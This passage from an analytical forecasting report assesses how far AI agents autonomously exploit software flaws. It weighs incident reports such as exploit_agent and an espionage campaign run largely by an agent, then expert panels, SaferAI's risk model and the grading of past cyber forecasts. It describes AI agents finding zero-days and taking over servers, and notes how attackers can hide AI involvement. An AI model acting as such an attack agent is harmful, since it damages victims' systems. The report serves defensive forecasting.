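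Investigators also miss AI attacks, and they are most likely to miss the most skilled ones. A skilled attacker can delete the comments from a script, run an open-weight model privately and put a password on the control panel. An exploit written by AI may then look no different from one written by a person. Italy's response team warned that each action an agent takes on a network resembles ordinary traffic when viewed alone. In the six-hour campaign, the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the addresses of a company the attacker had already broken into.

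Marketing and poor detection distort different things, so the two biases don't cancel out. Marketing mostly inflates adjectives, labels and percentages, since it is much harder to invent an exposed server, a CVE and a victim. Poor detection mostly reduces the number of known cases. A forecaster should therefore trust the details of a well-documented case more than its headline, and treat the number of such cases as a minimum.

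A third bias comes from publicity. After Google described exploit_agent on November 16, thousands of companies had a reason to look for agents in their logs. Some of the cases reported over the next eleven days may be older attacks that nobody had recognized.

Human help is also easy to miss. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an attack that started with a chat message to an agent. The agent's first exploit failed, and it found other targets and exploits without help. When it ran into logins it couldn't get past, the attacker continued by hand. An investigator who saw only the first half would have called the attack autonomous.

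### How likely were these reports without a broad shift?

In this report, a broad shift means that AI agents run at least a tenth of the attacks that exploit software flaws by the end of 2026.

A single discovery is often weak evidence of such a shift. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Google's analysts find 1% of all servers like the one with exploit_agent. If 500 criminals ran such servers, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − e^(−5), or 99%. If only 50 did, it would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.5. A first discovery is even weaker evidence of how many others exist if the analysts find a larger share of the servers. If they find 10%, they would almost certainly find at least one in both situations, and the ratio would be about 1.

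The probabilities below are judgments, with the reason for each in the last column.

| Report | Chance with a broad shift | Chance without one | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | One group is enough, and it was a year earlier |
| Zero-day with AI-style code | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | Criminals would try this as soon as models allowed it |
| PaperCut campaign | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | Attackers also hit new flaws this fast before AI |
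| exploit_agent | 90% | 45% | 2.0 | Google had looked for such a system and not found one before |
| MONAI Label | 80% | 45% | 1.8 | A chance find, but from a free tool that anyone can run |
| Unit 42's campaigns | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | Several campaigns, from a company that sells protection |
| Swiss cases, with the Italian and British warnings | 75% | 20% | 3.8 | Separate governments with their own victims and nothing to sell |

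Multiplying the seven ratios would be a serious mistake because the reports are not independent. The product, about 43, would raise a 20% probability to 91%. Free agent frameworks spread in the autumn of 2026, and a few busy operators using them could have produced several of these cases without a broad shift. All the investigators also started looking for such cases at the same time, in response to the same news.

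A combined ratio of about 4 seems more reasonable, which would raise a probability of 20% to 50%. This is only slightly higher than the ratio for the government reports alone, because the company reports cover much of the same activity. Someone who thinks the three governments were mostly reacting to one another, or to Google, should use a ratio closer to 2, which gives 33%.

### Existence, prevalence and effect

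The reports establish that agents have found a previously unknown flaw in a real victim's software and used it to take over a server. A person chose only the goal and the targets. The evidence is the attacker's own records, and CISA lists the flaw as exploited.

Threat intelligence reports are much less informative about prevalence. The British and Swiss reports point to an increase since September, and new ARTEX installations surged in the same months. But nobody has published the share of attacks that agents run. Switzerland reported five cases and has roughly 0.8% of the world's economy, so if other countries had cases in proportion, there would be about 600 worldwide. This estimate is very rough, because one operator could be behind all five cases, and Switzerland is in the calculation only because it had cases to report, which biases the estimate upward. Undetected attacks would make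 the true number higher.

The effect on exploitation is the least certain. Recorded Future (2026) found that ransomware gangs had better malware in the first half of 2026 but still got in by the same established methods. Most of the agent attacks in the November reports came later, after the period that Google's count of exploited flaws covers, so the modest rise in the counts doesn't contradict the alarm in November. If agents have changed exploitation since September, the change should first appear in the counts for the last four months of 2026.

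Even then, the counts could miss a lot. British officials say that attacks on familiar weaknesses have become faster, more persistent and cheaper. That would show up mainly in the number of victims per flaw, which no public source reports. Incident responders could come closest to providing that number, because they already know how each of their clients' attackers got in.

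## Using expert surveys, forecasting panels and risk models

Because incident reports cover past attacks and benchmarks measure only models, a forecast for 2027 also requires judgment about how many attackers will use agents and how much difference that will make. Published judgments come in four kinds. In opinion polls, security staff say what they expect. Expert panels estimate probabilities and amounts. On prediction platforms, people forecast an event and can change their forecasts until the question closes. Risk modelers break an attack into steps, ask experts about each step, and combine the answers with benchmark scores.

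### Opinions without probabilities

In a World Economic Forum survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity in the coming year. This figure measures how many respondents held that view, not the probability or size of the change. 87% called AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, but some may have meant flaws in their own companies' AI tools and others attackers who use AI. The answers about respondents' own behavior are easier to interpret. 64% assessed the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier.

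Warnings from prominent people are just as hard to turn into a forecast. In March, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reported that three security leaders thought AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* covers an open letter from more than 100 signatories about the time left to prepare defenses. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that by November, AI's boosters and its fiercest critics agreed that cyber disruptions would become a way of life. Agreement between people who usually disagree is some evidence, but anyone could have made the same prediction after Log4j.

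Systematic interviews do not necessarily produce a forecast. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked projects by importance and cost-effectiveness. A high rank means that a project seems worth doing, not that an attack is likely. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations could expand the market for services sold by Irregular, which employs three of its authors.

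The National Academies' June 2026 consultation predicted that AI will favor attackers in the near term, and that the advantage may shift to defenders later if they invest and coordinate, according to Galvin (2026) in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. This is a reason to doubt any forecast for 2027 in which the two sides gain equally. But Galvin gives no date for the shift, so the prediction is compatible with either a rise or a fall in exploitation in 2027 and can't change the probability of either by much.

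### What LEAP's panelists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 339 experts make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

In the ninth wave of questions, open from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists forecast the yearly losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. They forecast losses both for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030 and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians.

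| Losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The median expert expected cybercrime losses to grow more slowly from 2025 to 2031 than they did from 2022 to 2025, even with AI that surpasses the best humans. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion, growing about 27% a year. At that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The median forecasts imply growth of 14% a year with slow AI progress and 22% with rapid progress, which would make losses in 2031 52% higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more under rapid progress.

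The scenarios' medians in the 2026 column are already $6 billion apart, which is odd because the scenarios differ in what AI can do by 2030, and 2026 was almost half over when panelists answered. Some difference makes sense, because if AI progress is rapid by 2030, more of it has probably happened by 2026. But panelists may also have treated "rapid" as a cue to give a higher number, which would exaggerate the effect of AI in every column.

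The loss forecasts are mostly about fraud, whichever figures are right. Many panelists expected deepfakes, automated targeting and personalized messages to make deception a main cause of losses. Losses could reach $70 billion even if attackers exploited no more vulnerabilities than they do now, so the forecast can't be used to answer any of the four questions about 2027.

Respondents in the same wave also estimated the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Most of that probability presumably comes from the death threshold, because one accident can kill 50 people, while $100 billion is almost five times all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

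If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians, which is only approximate, gives

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16% by 2031,

or roughly 3% a year. Panelists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. If cyberattacks account for a third of the risk, which is an assumption, the chance of a disaster of this kind in 2027 is about 1%.

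Experts and superforecasters mostly agree. Where they differed in an earlier wave, covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts tended to expect more AI progress. On some questions in 2026, superforecasters expected more. They thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Neither group should be preferred automatically, since the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate on 38 earlier questions.

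### Prediction platforms and AI forecasters

Unlike a survey, a forecasting platform can keep its forecasts up to date, but only while people keep forecasting. In late 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a 6% chance that a Russian government cyberattack would physically damage energy or transport infrastructure in a NATO country, or cause casualties there, within 18 months (to about May 2027). The question covers attacks with or without AI, so the probability of an AI-enabled attack of this kind should have been at most 6%. RAND has since closed the platform, so nobody will update the figure, which predates Mythos Preview.

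The date of a crowd forecast matters even when many people take part. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about a state's AI-enabled attack on infrastructure, 67 people made 327 forecasts, and the crowd's last figure before the question closed on July 1, 2026, was 4%. Almost no time remained for a new attack by then, so the 4% mainly reflects the chance that one had already happened and the evidence would still emerge. The crowd's early figures are a better starting point for a similar question that covers a full half-year.

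The number of forecasters also matters. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025) showed a 19% chance of an attack by the end of 2025, based on three forecasters. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) showed about 1%, based on 84. The events differ too, but a fourth forecaster could have moved the 19% figure a lot.

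AI models can now make forecasts without a panel of human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces AIRO, a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. It covers harm from cyber incidents, among other risks, but its severity thresholds are very high, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Exploitation could change completely while causing far less harm than that.

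The case for trusting these forecasts is that models have caught up with superforecasters on the ForecastBench test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. The four models' probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, also vary widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%. AIRO's clearest advantage is that it can repeat the same question after every major incident at little cost.

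### How SaferAI's risk model works

Panels and platforms usually give one number for an outcome, and it can be hard to see how they reached it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built for SaferAI that shows the parts of its estimate.

They began by choosing nine attack scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. The least capable attackers are amateurs who send phishing emails, and the most capable are top state agencies that spy on governments. Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the target, to test whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger, better-defended organizations.

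For each scenario, the model calculates

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The researchers estimated an attack's chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving through the network and stealing data. They multiplied the success rates of the tactics an attack requires, which assumes that one failure ends the attack. This is a simplification, since real attackers can partly succeed at a step or try it again another way.

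The researchers next set a baseline without useful AI, taken mostly from incident data a few years old. A security expert reviewed the figures for each scenario.

The risk model uses benchmarks to estimate what AI adds. The researchers used BountyBench and Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles that they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. An expert considers the hardest task that an AI model can solve, then estimates each factor for attackers who have that model. Repeating this for harder tasks gives a curve that relates benchmark performance to each factor, such as the chance of getting into a network. When a better AI model comes out, researchers can use its benchmark result to read a new estimate from the curve without repeating the survey.

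Nine security experts made these estimates for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between, and gave a range for each answer. Language models simulating experts did the same for all the scenarios. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them. The pooled results show both how unsure each expert was and how far the experts disagreed.

With 2025 AI models, estimated damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose much further if AI was assumed to reliably solve every benchmark task. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single one of the four factors explained most of the increase in every scenario. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

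The simulated experts matched the human ones closely on success rates but often predicted much smaller increases in attackers, attempts and damage. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports better results for simulated experts. In one of its comparisons on cyber risk, a panel of language models agreed more closely with a human panel than two human panels agreed with each other. This may be because the models are good, or because human panels differ so much that matching one is easy.

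### A ransomware scenario with numbers

In one of SaferAI's scenarios, moderately skilled criminals break into small companies through software exposed to the internet, encrypt the companies' files and threaten to publish them. The example below follows the model's structure, but all the numbers are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
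| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 75 | 1.5 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Chance of running code | 60% | 75% | 1.25 |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance of stealing and encrypting files | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $440,000 | 1.1 |
| **Yearly damage** | **$60 million** | **$321 million** | **5.3** |

Without AI, 5,000 attempts succeed 3% of the time and create 150 victims. With AI, 9,000 attempts succeed 8.1% of the time and create 729. None of the seven underlying factors grew by more than half, but together they increased damage more than fivefold. Small biases also multiply. If the experts had overestimated each of the seven ratios by 10%, the true increase in damage would be 2.7-fold, about half the estimate.

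The success rates account for more than half of the increase (on a logarithmic scale), but they aren't the main source of uncertainty. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the 60% chance of running code could grow by a factor of at most 1.7, while the number of attempts has no such limit. Murray and colleagues also found that experts' estimates varied much more for quantities than for probabilities.

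Suppose the estimate of attempts could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the number of groups and the damage by a factor of 2 each, and the overall success rate by a factor of 1.5. If these errors are independent, the logarithms of the factors combine like the sides of a right triangle:

√((ln 3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 1.53

Damage could be anywhere from $70 million to $1.5 billion, a factor of about 4.6 (e^1.53) on either side of the central estimate. Knowing the success rate exactly would reduce that factor only to 4.4, while knowing the number of attempts would reduce it to 2.9. Benchmarks mostly help with success rates, so under these assumptions a forecaster would learn much more from data on how often criminals attack than from benchmarks.

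SaferAI also assumes that every attacker in the scenario has full access to AI and uses it. If groups that had adopted AI accounted for only a tenth of the potential damage, damage would rise by a factor of 1 + 0.1 × 4.3, or about 1.4, instead of 5.3. The results are therefore closer to an estimate of what AI could do after everyone adopts it than to a forecast for a particular year. A forecast for 2027 would also have to account for delays in access and adoption.

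The model's link to benchmarks is weak in places. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion of the method, a defender of the model concedes that relying on two benchmarks is probably its main limitation. Some experts had objected that their benchmark task had little to do with the attack step they were estimating. A critic in the discussion suggests asking experts directly about the outcome. That would avoid multiplying seven guesses, but it wouldn't show whether two experts disagree about the AI or about the criminals. The model helps to locate such disagreements, though it is less useful for settling them.

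### Where surveys go wrong

Even a precise question can exclude the event people care about. LEAP asked experts when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two strongest models. The directive didn't count because the question covered only initial releases, and the models had already been released.

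Readers can also misread a good answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported one result as a probability, although panelists had been predicting a collective judgment. The institute later corrected it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticizes a summary of LEAP's fifth wave for calling superforecasters the most bullish group on AI forecasting. Many of them had written that an early AI win on ForecastBench wouldn't mean much, so the written reasons for a forecast can matter more than the median.

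Few people know both AI and attackers well. In *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that criminals usually innovate when they lose a source of income, not when a new technology appears. An AI expert who doesn't know this may assume that criminals will adopt each capability as soon as they can, while a security expert who understands criminals may have an outdated idea of what AI can do.

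A clear example of the second problem comes from biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median respondent thought that models wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that models already matched such a team.

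AI specialists' forecasts also fall behind AI progress. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists to predict the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

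Forecasts of what will happen if models gain an ability stay useful longer than forecasts of when they will gain it. The biology experts had also estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, at 0.3% normally and 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including the one on the virology test. Their date was wrong, but the 1.5% was still useful evidence about the risk once models had those abilities. A useful cyber survey would ask how many vulnerabilities attackers will exploit if open-weight models can turn most patches into exploits. Testing the models is a better way to determine when they can do this.

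### When a panel adds information

A large panel is less informative than its size suggests if its members have all read the same reports. When n people make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. With 339 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two people. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is fewer than ten. (Nobody has measured the correlation for cyber forecasts.) Asking more experts of the same kind would barely help, whereas asking people with different sources might.

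The same overlap creates a risk of double counting. Suppose a forecaster has already used Google's count of exploited flaws and the reports of agent attacks. A high figure from panelists who cite the same sources should then have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The figure deserves more weight if the panelists' reasons include a base rate or an obstacle that the forecaster had missed.

Surveys are most useful when respondents know things that nobody has published. Incident responders are the best example, because confidentiality usually keeps them from describing their cases. Researchers could ask responders at twenty companies, separately and before any discussion, how many break-ins they investigated last quarter, how many began with an exploited vulnerability, and in how many of those they found evidence of an AI agent. Without naming any clients, the totals would provide an estimate of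 how common agent attacks are, which neither LEAP nor SaferAI's model can supply.

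## Checking how past cyber forecasts turned out

The accuracy of similar past forecasts helps show how much weight a forecast about 2027 deserves. People have predicted automated hacking and catastrophic cyberattacks for decades, but most of the predictions gave no probability, and many gave no date.

### Scoring forecasts with and without numbers

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is

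(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative question about a state's AI-enabled attack on infrastructure, the crowd's last forecast was 4% and no such attack happened, so it scored (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016. If the attack had happened, the score would have been 0.92. (Some platforms add the score for the "No" answer, which doubles every figure.)

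The score of 0.0016 overstates the crowd's accuracy because it uses only the closing forecast. A fairer score would average over every day the question was open. If the crowd's forecast had fallen in a straight line from 20% to 4% (a hypothetical path), its average score would have been about 0.017, ten times as high. It would also take hundreds of questions, not one, to show whether 4% was a better estimate than 1%.

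A forecast without a probability takes more work to grade. The grader has to quote the claim, settle on a fair reading, and compare it with events, and sometimes no grade is possible. In October 2012, for example, US defense secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", which he described as "an attack that would cause physical destruction and the loss of life". He said it could happen and gave no date. A fair reading might be that within ten years, a cyberattack would kill people in the United States and cripple important services, and no known attack has done that.

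But "could" fits any probability above zero. If Panetta meant a 5% chance each year, there was a 49% chance of fourteen quiet years (0.95¹⁴). If he meant 20% a year, there was a 4% chance. The record is therefore strong evidence only against the higher estimate.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) avoids this problem by using words with fixed meanings. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%. The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. Their forecasts can be scored almost as if they were numerical, at least where it is clear what would count as wrong.

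### The grades

The table covers forecasts from 2012 to 2026. Two concern automated hacking before language models could do it. The Cyber Grand Challenge was a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which seven computers attacked and patched software without human help. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, considered technologies available or plausible within five years. The industry predictions come from yearly lists by McAfee and Google and from the analyst firm Gartner.

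| Forecast | Fair reading | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panetta, 2012 | A deadly, crippling cyberattack on the US within ten years | None | Too alarmed on this reading, but strictly ungradable |
| Hopes after the Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Machines widely find, exploit and patch flaws in ordinary software without experts by 2021 | They didn't | Too early |
| McAfee, 2016 | Ransomware declines in the second half of 2017 | It kept growing for years | Too low |
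| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Criminals use AI to imitate voices and to automate hacking by early 2023 | Voices yes, hacking no | Half right, half too early |
| Gartner, 2021 | Attackers harm or kill people through industrial control systems by 2025 | No confirmed case | Too alarmed |
| Google, 2023 | Attackers exploit more zero-days in 2024 than in 2023 | 78, down from 100 | Too high |
| NCSC, January 2024 | About a 30% chance of advanced AI attacks before 2025 | None known | Right |
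| NCSC, January 2024 | AI helps skilled attackers very little in moving through networks before 2026 | A state group's agent did much of this work in 2025 | Too slow |
| Guo and colleagues, April 2025 | AI helps attackers more than defenders in the short term | No agreed measure | Ungradable |
| NCSC, May 2025 | About a 30% chance of fully automated advanced attacks before 2027 | Google reported one in November 2026 | Probably too slow |
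| NCSC, May 2025 | At least a 95% chance that AI shortens the time to exploitation | Measures disagree | Not yet gradable |
| AISI's trend, November 2025 | The horizon goes on doubling every 8 months | It grew faster | Too slow |
| AISI's trend, February 2026 | The horizon goes on doubling every 4.7 months | It probably grew faster | Too slow |
| Google, November 2025 | Most attackers use AI for something in 2026 | Google thinks so, but nobody has counted | Probably right |
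| RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd, closing forecast | 4% chance of a state's AI-enabled attack disrupting infrastructure | No | Brier score 0.0016 |

### Automated hacking, forecast too early and then too late

DARPA wanted machines that could find flaws, write patches and install them on a live network in real time. Its 2016 contest showed that machines could do this in a simplified operating system built for the event. The winning machine, Mayhem, then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last. In the following years, automatic bug finders came into wide use, but people still set them up and wrote most of the exploits and patches. By the time Guo and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, machines in a later DARPA contest had found and patched zero-days in real software. This came later than hoped, and it relied partly on language models, which barely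 existed at the time of the first contest.

Brundage and colleagues did better because they named several kinds of attack. They expected AI to make labor-intensive attacks such as personalized phishing cheap enough to run at scale, and criminals to use synthetic voices for impersonation. In 2019, criminals reportedly used an imitation of an executive's voice to defraud a British energy company of €220,000. Brundage and colleagues also expected automated exploitation of software, but the first well-documented case came in 2025, when a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, more than two years after the forecast period ended. Strictly, the five-year period applied to the technology and not to its use by criminals, so a generous grader could give them full marks.

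NCSC's January 2024 assessment expected AI to help attackers most with deceiving people. It judged that advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, and no such uses are known from that period. If "unlikely" is taken as a 30% probability, that judgment gets a Brier score of 0.09.

The same assessment's table of expected gains was less accurate. It forecast that over two years even the most capable states would get only "minimal uplift" in moving through a network after a break-in. Within those two years, Anthropic reported a campaign in which an agent did most of the tactical work, including moving through networks. One campaign doesn't prove that states in general gained much, so the forecast may have been wrong only about the best-equipped attackers.

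The assessment is hard to prove wrong for two reasons. First, its text and table conflict. The text says any gain in writing malware and exploits would "highly likely" be limited to attackers who were already capable, but the table gives novices a moderate gain and organized criminals a minimal one, so a novice with an AI-written exploit would contradict the text and confirm the table. Second, NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI, so any rise in attacks would count as confirming the forecast, whatever caused it.

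In its May 2025 assessment, NCSC made a bolder forecast: the most significant development would highly likely come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit writing. Only 16 months earlier, it had ranked deception first. This was an excellent forecast. By the end of 2026, almost every public argument about AI and hacking was about finding flaws and writing exploits.

NCSC's judgment on full automation has probably turned out wrong. It wrote that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. In November 2026, Google described exploit_agent, which wrote exploits from patches and attacked websites without human approval. A 30% forecast of such attacks gets a Brier score of 0.49 if exploit_agent counts and 0.09 if it doesn't.

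The grade depends on the word "advanced", which NCSC didn't define. Someone could argue that stealing data from French websites is not advanced, and that the agents that found the MONAI Label zero-day needed a person to choose the targets. The claim about skilled attackers is harder to defend, because whoever ran exploit_agent left its server open to the internet. But NCSC also wrote that technical surprise was likely.

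Five of the six key judgments in NCSC's May 2025 assessment use "almost certainly". Most of these, such as the judgment that AI will make parts of intrusions more effective, are nearly impossible to get wrong. A forecaster can get an excellent average Brier score from such safe predictions while giving readers little information. NCSC took a risk with its judgment on automation, so that judgment is a better test of its foresight.

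The judgment about speed is easier to test than most, but published measures of time to exploitation conflict. The same assessment said AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems that have not installed available patches. That prediction looks right so far, since Google attributes most of the 2026 rise in exploitation to n-days.

Guo and colleagues' finding that AI attacks on software were mostly confined to research was a fair description of early 2025, but it soon went out of date. They cautioned at the time that most public reports describe an attack's final damage and not how the attackers carried out each step, so they may have missed some real uses of AI. Their forecast that attackers would benefit more than defenders in the short term can't be graded without a way to compare the benefits to each side. Since then, defenders have found thousands of flaws with AI and attackers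 have exploited more flaws, but subtracting one count from the other wouldn't show who benefited more.

### Capability trends

AISI says its exponential curve is not a prediction, so the grade here belongs to anyone who used it as one. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. About nine months later, AISI put the frontier at roughly 2 hours with the same token limit. Starting from 16 minutes, the two doubling times would have given

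16 × 2^(9/8) ≈ 35 minutes

16 × 2^(9/4.7) ≈ 60 minutes.

The horizon was therefore about twice as long as the faster trend implied and more than three times as long as the slower one implied. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at the time, so these extrapolations may start too low. But the faster trend would have been right only if the best model in September had a horizon of about 32 minutes, twice Sonnet's.

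The Lyptus trend is harder to grade. The newest models in that study were above both of its fitted lines, which suggests that the lines were too flat, but testing the trend properly requires models released later and measured on the same tasks. Lyptus's results can't be used to grade Peters's 2025 trend either, because Lyptus changed the tasks and the human times.

### Warnings of damage and the industry's yearly lists

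The phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" dates from at least 1991, long before Panetta's speech. Serious attacks did follow, including one that cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015 and the NotPetya malware, which did damage in 2017 that the White House put at $10 billion. The first came from a state at war with its neighbor, and the second spread far beyond its original targets, so neither was the surprise blow that the phrase suggests.

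Warnings can also prevent what they predict. If Panetta's speech persuaded power companies to spend more on security, he would deserve some credit for a quiet decade. This can't be checked, and the same defense could be made for any failed warning, so a grader should mention the possibility but still score the forecast.

Security companies publish lists of predictions each winter, and most entries say that something already growing will keep growing. The useful ones predict a direction and can be proved wrong. Google expected more zero-day exploitation in 2024, after a record 2023, but its own count fell by 22%. Errors like this are common because an unusually high year tends to be followed by a lower one. McAfee made the opposite mistake at the end of 2016, when it predicted that new defenses and police work would reduce ransomware in the second half of 2017.

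Google later predicted that AI use would become normal among attackers in 2026, and it says the prediction came true. Any forecast is less reliably judged by the people who made it, and Google's definition is loose enough to include a criminal who asks a chatbot to fix a script.

Four industry predictions are far too few to judge an industry by, and these four all had a direction clear enough to grade, which not every prediction does. A fair test would collect every dated prediction from, say, ten companies' lists over eight years and have two people grade them without knowing who made them.

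### EPSS gives every flaw a probability

Some forecasting in security is routine, numerical and easy to check. Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), gives each published CVE a probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. EPSS covered about 330,000 CVEs in May 2026 (Gamblin, 2026, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*).

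Security companies supply the system with records of exploitation attempts that their sensors detected. A statistical model identifies what the attacked flaws had in common, using facts such as the vendor, the flaw's age, the wording of its description and whether exploit code is public. It then uses these patterns to score every other flaw, and updates the scores as new facts arrive.

FIRST tested the scores on October 2023, when there were 139,473 CVEs and its partners saw attempts to exploit 3,852 of them.

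| Which flaws a defender fixes | Number fixed | Exploited flaws among them | Share of all exploited flaws caught | Share of fixes that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63% | 65% |

A defender who followed EPSS would have caught somewhat fewer of the exploited flaws with less than a twentieth of the work. That is a forecasting success, and no other forecast in this field has been checked against nearly as many outcomes.

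The Brier score would not show the success. Attackers exploited 2.8% of the flaws that month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 2.8% chance would have averaged about 0.027, which looks far better than the 0.25 for answering 50%, without distinguishing between any of the flaws. When events are rare, it is better to measure how many of the exploited flaws a system caught and how many false alarms it raised.

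EPSS has limits that matter for forecasting AI's effect on exploitation. Many flaws attacked in a given month were also attacked the month before, and predicting continued attacks is easier than predicting the first one. There is little evidence about a new flaw at first, so it often gets a low score, even if attackers exploit it a day later. Sensors also mostly detect attacks they have been programmed to recognize. The test predates agents that could write reliable exploits. If attackers no longer need public exploit code, one of the model's best predictors becomes less useful.

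That weakness could make EPSS useful for detecting change. The sum of the scores for a group of flaws is the predicted number that attackers will exploit. Suppose the scores of all high-severity flaws published in one month add up to 50, and attackers exploit 80 of them within 30 days. A gap like that, repeated over several months, would suggest that attackers no longer behaved as they did in the training data. Better sensors could also produce a gap, so it would be worth checking whether old flaws showed the same excess.

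### FIRST's yearly count and the surge of 2026

FIRST also forecasts the number of CVEs published worldwide each year. Its statistical models extrapolate from past publication counts to give a central estimate and a range. Partway through 2025, SC Media (2025) reported a similar estimate from CVEForecast, a dashboard that retrieves new data daily and ranks several models by their recent accuracy.

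| Forecast | Central estimate | Range | Count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST for 2025 | 45,505 | 41,000 to 50,000 | 49,972 | 9% low |
| CVEForecast for 2025 | 46,886 | none given | 48,150 | 3% low |
| FIRST for 2026 | 59,427 | 30,012 to 117,673 | 109,348 by December 5 | at least 46% low |
| Gamblin's revision for 2026 | 65,632 | none given | 109,348 by December 5 | at least 40% low |

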